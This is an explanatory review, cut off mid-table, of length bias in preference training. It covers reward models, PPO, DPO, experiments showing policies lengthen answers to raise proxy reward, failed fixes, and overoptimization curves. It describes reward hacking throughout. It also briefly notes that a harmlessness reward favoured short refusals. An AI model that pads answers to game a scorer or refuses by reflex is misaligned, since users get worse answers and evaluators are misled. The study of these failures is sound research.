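# Length bias and reward-model exploitation in academic RLHF and DPO pipelines

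## How preference training works and where length can enter

Preference training is a stage in building chatbots and other assistants from language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After its initial training on large amounts of text, it can continue almost any passage but often fails to do what a user asks. In preference training, people or other language models choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones.

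Models tend to write longer answers after preference training. Some of the added length carries useful content, but some appears only because the training signal rates long answers above short ones, whatever the extra words contribute. Raising a training score without doing the task any better is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, particularly length, as its most common form.

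### From preference pairs to a reward model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, and ChatGPT followed the same method. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred (chosen) and a dispreferred (rejected) answer. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Last, they trained the language model, known at this stage as the policy, to write answers that get high scores. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the final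 step 31,000. The final step needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

The labels contain only comparisons, so the method needs a way to get from comparisons to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r(x,y_1)\, -\, r(x,y_2)\,]}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. If $y_1$ has a reward of 1.0 and $y_2$ has a reward of 0.0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Rewards of 6.0 and 5.0 give the same result, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

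To fit the reward model, researchers minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The reward model $r_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts a difference in reward into the Bradley-Terry probability. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer with reward 1.0, and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the order the labellers gave.

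This loss does not account for why a labeller chose an answer. If labellers chose the longer answer somewhat more than half the time, a reward model can lower its loss by adding a little to the score for every token. Suppose it adds 0.01 per token regardless of content. An answer with 100 superfluous tokens then scores one point higher than an equally good short one, and the predicted preference for it is again 0.73. Preference labels are noisy, which leaves considerable room for such cues to affect the scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, reports that the researchers agreed with one another on the better summary only about 73% of the time.

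### Training the policy, with and without a reward model

Once there is a reward model, the policy is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (usually the model as it stood after SFT), $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The prompts $x$ now come without labels, and the policy writes the answers $y$ itself. Most early RLHF work did the maximising with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Stiennon and colleagues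 give two reasons for the KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers near those on which the reward model was trained.

The objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with reward; $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. This can greatly amplify a small bias. In the earlier example, two equally good answers differ by one point of reward because one is 100 tokens longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller picks the longer one 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.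 With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 7.4. Training may not reach the optimum, but it moves in this direction.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

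$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

$D$, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ have the same meanings as in the reward-model loss, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ still sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted preference is 0.5. Training then raises the implicit reward of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with most weight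 on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint is still present through the reference model. The reward is also still present, implicit in the policy, and a preference for length can distort it there too.

To find out whether training helped, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. In most cases, a language model called a judge model decides which of the two answers is better. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used, low-cost version of this evaluation, with 805 test instructions and 13 simulated annotators made by prompting commercial models in different ways. In its tests, a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 66% of the time.

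### Length bias and length exploitation

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable score that the algorithm optimises in place of real answer quality. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) treats the exploitation of reward models as an instance of this law. For a while the proxy and the quality of the answers may rise together. Overoptimisation begins when raising the proxy further lowers real quality, or a stand-in for it such as human ratings.

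Length bias is the tendency of a scorer, whether a human labeller, a reward model or a judge model, to favour answers for their length when quality is held fixed. Length exploitation occurs when a policy's answers grow longer because length raises their score. The two can differ greatly in size. In the two public datasets that Park and colleagues used, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO on these data produced answers about twice as long on average.

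Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports an experiment with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. Measured chat quality also improved, so the added length is hard to dismiss as pure padding.

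### When a longer answer is a better one

One AlpacaFarm test prompt asks for a discussion of the causes of the Great Depression, which a one-line reply would answer poorly. Stiennon and colleagues describe a trade-off in summarization between covering more of the original post and being concise. Deciding how to balance the two is part of the task. Their trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and labellers rated those summaries higher on every dimension, especially coverage.

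They also tried to control for length. Differences in length accounted for about a third of the gap between their largest feedback-trained model and its supervised counterpart. Against summaries written by people, the preference for the feedback-trained models fell by about 5% after the adjustment, and labellers still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Most of the improvement remained, but length had limited room to vary because the researchers had kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long.

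Another approach is to change the question labellers answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked labellers to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality.

Good answers to hard questions are often long, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence of bias on its own. Showing bias requires comparing responses that differ in length but not in quality, or a statistical adjustment that approximates this comparison. Correcting for length is risky for the same reason, since a penalty that removes padding can also remove necessary content.

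### Where length can enter

Length bias can first enter through the preference labels. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model was often too verbose and attributed this to overoptimization and to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. When a language model supplies the labels, its own length bias enters the data in the same way.

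A reward model can then give length more weight than the labels justify. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried interventions at several points of the pipeline and concluded that reward models were the dominant source of the length problem in their experiments. This is partly because a reward model learns from answers within a certain range of lengths and must later score answers from a policy that has moved outside that range. The error can also favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some current reward models are less accurate when the correct answer is the verbose one.

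Length bias can enter through the training loss even when the reward has none, because the loss has to combine contributions from many tokens. If every token in a batch counts equally, a long answer carries more weight than a short one. If the loss averages within each answer, a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong answer. This second effect is consistent with a finding by Liu and colleagues, cited in the code-quality review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), that GRPO artificially lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes answers that were often correct but kept getting longer for no gain. Its fix changes how the loss aggregates tokens and leaves the reward alone. Length can also enter through DPO's implicit reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback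 on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of an answer as a product over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, and a longer answer has more terms.

Length bias can also enter at the final stage, evaluation, where a judge that favours longer answers can hide bias introduced earlier. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates under GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Better models may also use more varied words, so the figure does not measure bias directly. But if the judge and the reward model both favour length, a policy that has only become wordier will look improved by both measures, so some benchmarks now report a length-controlled win rate.

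### The academic setting

Much of the evidence comes from loosely academic groups, meaning universities and nonprofit institutes that work with open base models, public preference data and modest computing budgets, often with co-authors from industry. Singhal and colleagues are typical. They worked at the University of Texas at Austin, Princeton and Salesforce, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Salesforce and Amazon. Their base model was Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so that PPO would fit on a limited number of graphics processors. Park and colleagues, at Stanford, used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and released nothing for public use. These groups' aims are more independent of the large companies than their materials are, since the base models, preference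 data and judges often come from those companies.

Singhal and colleagues list six earlier papers that had noticed RLHF makes answers longer, and complain that the field had largely dismissed this as an artifact of PPO. That is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who measured the effect and adjusted for it, and to OpenAI, which attributed it to its labels. The criticism better fits Ouyang and colleagues, who list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the model's remaining simple mistakes, next to made-up facts. Singhal and colleagues studied length directly and found that PPO with a reward for length alone came close to PPO with a learned reward model.

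## From preference data to longer answers under PPO

The length-only reward was part of a larger experiment in which Singhal and colleagues traced length bias from the preference labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They used three public datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human annotators. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both replies. The rejected reply came from a prompt with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

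For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then ran PPO from a public SFT model for 150 to 200 steps, which took about 16 hours on two GPUs. They tested each policy on 500 held-out prompts, using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators as the judge.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model orders correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
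| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

### A slight lean in the labels, a strong one in the reward model

A crude way to measure a dataset's preference for longer answers is to count how often the longer answer in a pair is labelled as the better one. With no such preference, this would happen half the time. It happened 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Some of this modest preference may be legitimate.

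The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than the preference data did. For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers and computed the correlation between length and reward, then averaged the correlations over prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some questions call for longer answers than others. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt.

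A stronger preference for longer answers in the labels does not predict a stronger length bias in the reward model. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest such preference in its labels, yet its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. That reward model is also the least accurate of the three, and beats a rule that always picks the longer answer by less than six percentage points.

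To look for the cause, the researchers trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch from the second onwards, they recorded the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one for every pair, then averaged each pair's differences to get its "confidence". This value is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly and negative when it doesn't, and it is further from zero when the margin is wider. Most values were close to zero, so the reward models had learned little from most of the data.

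They then grouped the pairs by the reward model's confidence in the chosen answer and applied the length rule to each group. The rule's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. The chosen answer was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored a longer rejected answer above a shorter chosen one. They explain that a small number of easy pairs, most of them consistent with length, dominate what the reward model learns, while the remaining pairs are too noisy or too hard for it to learn anything deeper from them.

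The reward models' high confidence on pairs where the longer answer won is good evidence that they rely on length, but weaker evidence that easy pairs cause this reliance. Confidence is computed from the reward model's own scores, so a model that relied on length for any other reason would show the same pattern. A more direct test is to remove the easy pairs. When Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on roughly half of the data, keeping only low-confidence pairs, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell in all three settings. Easy pairs may therefore explain much of the length bias on Stack, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it on WebGPT.

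The direction of the bias depends on what the labels reward. The same researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and its scores had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO against it did not lengthen answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. The policy's outputs eventually began to look strange, so the harmlessness reward seems to have depended on shallow cues other than length.

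### How much of the reward gain comes from length

PPO raised the average reward and lengthened the answers in all three settings. The added reward could come from better answers of the same length or from longer answers, which score higher anyway. Singhal and colleagues separated the two with a measure they call non-length reward gain.

They began by sorting the answers of the SFT model and of the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average reward of the SFT answers from the average reward of the PPO answers. They then averaged these differences over all buckets, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of answers in it:

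$$\mathrm{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

$b$ indexes the buckets, $n_b$ is the total number of answers from both models in bucket $b$, and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bucket. Dividing NRG by the total gain in average reward gives the share of the gain that remains when answers of similar length are compared.

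A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each model writes 100 answers, which fall into two buckets.

| Bucket (all numbers invented) | SFT answers | Their average reward | PPO answers | Their average reward | Gain within bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 tokens | 90 | 0.0 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 181–200 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 70 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The SFT model averages 0.10 overall and the PPO policy averages 0.87, a gain of 0.77. The short bucket holds 120 answers and the long one 80, so the non-length gain is (120 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.14, or 18% of the total. The other 82% comes from PPO moving 60 answers from the low-scoring short bucket to the high-scoring long one.

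The real figures were as follows. The last row comes from a repeat with a KL penalty three times as strong.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

When the comparison holds length fixed, almost all of the gain disappears on WebGPT and nearly three quarters of it disappears on RLCD. The 2.0% that remains on WebGPT is less precise than it looks. After ordinary PPO, few answers were as short as the SFT model's, so few length buckets had enough answers from both models for a useful comparison. The stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so the 15.1% from that repeat is probably more reliable, and it still means that length explains most of the gain.

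Stack looks like the exception, with 53.4% of its gain independent of length. The researchers suggest that a reward model can use more than length to score answers to technical questions. They also point out that the SFT answers on Stack, which averaged 203 tokens, were already close to the 256-token limit. PPO raised the average to that limit. With little room to lengthen its answers, the policy had to increase reward in other ways, so the 53.4% may reflect the limit as much as the data.

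Non-length gain can also miss improvements that make answers longer. If PPO teaches a policy to add a useful explanation, the answer moves to a longer bucket and the improvement is attributed to length. Two of the paper's sample questions show that a longer answer may or may not be better. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent several sentences on the options it had rejected. The other question asks why adults do not roll out of bed. The SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy gave a longer answer that was no better, discussing comfort, safety, medical conditions and medication before settling mostly on choice and comfort.

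### A reward for length alone

If PPO mostly optimises length, a reward that contains nothing else should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the length of answer $y$ and $L$ is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. Nothing in the formula depends on what the answer says. The KL penalty stayed in place.

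One added comparison used the same length reward without the KL penalty. The other involved no training and kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
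| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about four percentage points. The learned reward, trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs, is therefore indistinguishable in every setting from the length reward, which only counts tokens.

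It would be easy to conclude that PPO's improvement consists of extra words and a judge that likes them. The judge may well favour length, and the researchers say so themselves, which is why they put more weight on their other measures. But on WebGPT and RLCD the table does not fit that account. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT and won 48% of the time, while length-only PPO averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD the gap was 12 points, again in favour of the shorter answers. Length-only PPO must have changed something besides length. (The longest of eight random samples may often be the one that rambled, so this comparison does not clear the judge of length bias altogether.)

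Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty explains why PPO lengthens answers with fuller description instead of repetitive filler. Filler is improbable under the reference model, so it incurs a large penalty. Fuller, more descriptive answers incur a smaller one because the SFT model already produces them some of the time. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, which fits this explanation. However, those answers were also much longer, at 163 tokens against 98, so the win rate may have fallen simply because they were too long.

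Stack differs here too. All four methods ended at about 250 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons, so length could explain the entire improvement. This is surprising because the non-length gain was largest on Stack. The policy gained a good deal of reward unrelated to length, but the judge rated its answers no higher than the longest of eight untrained samples.

A reward with no information about content can produce a 58% win rate over the SFT model, so a win rate of that size is no evidence that the learned reward captures anything about content. The policies trained on these two rewards may still differ in answer quality. On WebGPT, one wrote answers nearly twice as long as the other, and the researchers compared each policy with the SFT model but did not compare the two directly.

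### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth at several points in the pipeline. Their changes to PPO were these:

- **A stronger KL penalty.** They tripled the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Higher values kept the policy from learning.
- **A length penalty.** They added $(1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, with $N$ close to the SFT model's average length and $\sigma$ a running standard deviation of the rewards.
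- **Dropping long outputs.** They took answers more than 24 tokens above the SFT average out of each batch and put other sampled answers in their place.
- **Reward scaling.** They rescaled each batch of rewards by its recent mean and standard deviation, a common way to stabilise PPO.

The other three changes were to the preference data. One was the training on low-confidence pairs described above. For length balancing, they discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. For augmentation, they took the rejected answer from a pair and labeled it as preferred over an answer to an unrelated prompt, which rewards relevance to the question. These new pairs added 25% to the data.

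The win rates below are against standard PPO, so 50% means no difference. Average length in tokens is in brackets, and a dash marks a run that failed to raise its reward or has no reported result.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 44% (72) |
| Long outputs dropped | 48% (127) | – | – |
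| Reward scaling | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Length-balanced pairs | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Augmented pairs | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

None of the changes to PPO eliminated the growth in answer length. In every run where the model learned at all, answers stayed longer than the SFT model's and reward stayed below that of standard PPO. On WebGPT, some of the changes still shortened answers with little loss in win rate. Reward scaling, for example, cut the average from 230 tokens to 128 and lowered the win rate by only one point, well within the margin of error.

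Penalising or dropping long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all. The researchers take this as a sign of how much PPO depends on length. That is plausible given the correlation of 0.72 between length and reward, since a length penalty then cancels much of the reward PPO could gain. A badly sized penalty would produce the same failure, though. The researchers tried several variants and found that stricter ones generally did worse.

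The most informative result came from balancing the data, which reduced the correlation between reward and length on Stack from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO against this reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for standard PPO. The judge preferred these shorter answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. So PPO can improve answers while shortening them, and this judge's preferences don't depend only on length.

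The same reward model looked worse on the usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs, which fell from 70% to 61.9%. Those pairs favor longer answers, as the original training pairs do, so a reward model that stops using length gets fewer of them right.

Balancing did not work on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy after balancing was 52.6%, barely better than chance. Either the first model had learned mostly length, or balancing left too few pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer and shorter answers now won equally often. The reward model can still pick up length from balanced data if the pairs in which the longer answer wins are also the clearest ones. Whether a correction works seems to depend on what else the labels contain, and only Stack had another signal that was both learnable and separate from length.

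Augmentation left reward-model accuracy the same or slightly higher in all three settings and cut the correlations between length and reward to between 0.35 and 0.43. On RLCD, however, the policy's answers were 112 tokens long, compared with 94 under standard PPO. A correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, but the policy responds to how much reward each extra token earns, so a lower correlation does not guarantee shorter answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

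### Independent measurements from the same year

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University found the same bias in reward models trained on a different dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The Pearson correlation between reward and length was 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ (an open multilingual model), 0.28 for one built on Llama, and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca (Llama fine-tuned on instructions).

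These are well below the Texas figures, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. Shen and colleagues calculated theirs over the whole evaluation set. Reward scores are comparable only within a prompt, so pooling many prompts adds variation unrelated to length, which lowers the correlation. HH-RLHF also includes the harmlessness pairs on which Singhal and colleagues found a negative correlation. The lower numbers therefore neither contradict the higher ones nor show that HH-RLHF is the safer dataset.

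All three Fudan policies gave longer answers after PPO, but higher correlations went with smaller increases. On HH-RLHF prompts, the Alpaca policy's answers grew by 34%, the Llama policy's by 7% and the BLOOMZ policy's by 2%. The starting models also differ in other ways, but this is a second case in which the correlation was a poor guide to how much answers would lengthen under PPO.

Shen and colleagues also ran PPO with something close to a length-only reward. Their length correction splits the reward model in two, and one part is a small model trained on inputs with random noise added so that it would learn length and little else. They used this small model alone as the reward. On a second dialogue dataset, rm-static, the resulting policy outscored ordinary PPO under all four of the group's own reward models, including two that they had corrected for length. But under a third-party reward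 model built on GPT-J, the policy scored 0.152, below both the SFT model at 0.193 and ordinary PPO at 0.291.

The AlpacaFarm judge rated a length reward and a learned reward about equally, but an outside reward model rated the learned one much higher. The comparison is imperfect because the noisy model may have picked up other coarse cues along with length, and the GPT-J model has its own biases. Still, it suggests that the tie in the Texas experiment may be partly due to the judge. It also shows that scorers from the same laboratory and the same data can reveal little about a bias they share.

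A smaller test on the Reddit summaries supports the importance of the KL penalty. PPO's summaries had an average length of 220 without the penalty and 51 with it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% to 42%.

### Newer models

All of this work used models that were small in 2023 and are now old. To test whether size mattered, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but accuracy rose only slightly. They also found that DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, so the effect was not limited to PPO.

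Newer reward models still show the correlation with length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one from Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. The chosen responses in these pairs are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Yet the model's scores correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking loss itself tends to make reward models favor longer answers, even when the data contain no such preference.

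That fits the failure of length balancing on RLCD, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A minority of very long rejected answers could raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer won most pairs. Some of the correlation on RM-Bench may also reflect real quality, and the same study's corrected model only lowered it to 0.47. *One Bias After Another* reports lower rank correlations on a different test set for two open 8-billion-parameter reward models, 0.37 for one from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. None of these studies measured correlation among several answers to one prompt, as the 2023 study did, so we can't tell from their results whether reward models have improved since then.

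*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* comes closest to a policy-level replication. It used GRPO instead of PPO, a strong 2025 reward model from Skywork, and Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off. Answer length doubled in both the 8-billion-parameter model and the 4-billion one. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the 4-billion model's answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens while its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

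The researchers then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to others for the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model now scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers of 1,178 tokens, practically its original length, whereas ordinary GRPO had reached 90.6 with answers twice as long. This tests the role of length more directly than non-length reward gain does, because it removes the growth in length and measures what remains. All of the improvement remained, so the doubling in length had no detectable benefit on the benchmark, and the policy had clearly learned something other than length from the reward model. This is a better result for learned rewards than WebGPT gave in 2023.

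Length growth on this scale is not inevitable either. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash against the same Skywork reward model without controlling length. Outputs grew by only about 10%, while average scores over three benchmarks rose from 20.5 to 32.0 and from 43.0 to 60.3, respectively. The training prompts and algorithm were different, and the token counts include reasoning as well as final answers, so the visible answers may have grown by more than 10%. Despite its higher average, GLM-4.7-Flash also got worse at following precise instructions, which checking length alone would have missed. Its score on IFBench, which tests this ability, fell from 53.0 to 40.1, while its creative-writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6.

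## Overoptimization measured with open reward models

A program can measure answer length during training by counting tokens, but quality is harder to track. To find the point at which further optimisation makes answers worse, researchers need ratings at many stages of a run, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a large reward model instead of human raters. Academic groups later repeated the experiment with open models and public data.

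### A gold reward model in place of people

The researchers call the stand-in the gold reward model and treat its scores as the truth. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer.
2. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these pairs.
3. They optimise the policy against the proxy alone.
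4. Along the way, they score the policy's answers with the gold model, which has no influence on the optimisation.

The point where the gold score starts to fall marks the onset of overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They made 100,000 preference pairs and held back a tenth for testing. They always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise.

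The experiments used both PPO, without a KL penalty, and best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the selected answers are distributed differently from ordinary samples. The KL divergence between the two distributions is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n tested.

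### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curve differs between best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient.) Both coefficients depend on the method, the proxy, and the proxy's training data.

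The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. The table gives the solutions, followed by an example with invented coefficients.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
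| Invented coefficients | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ |
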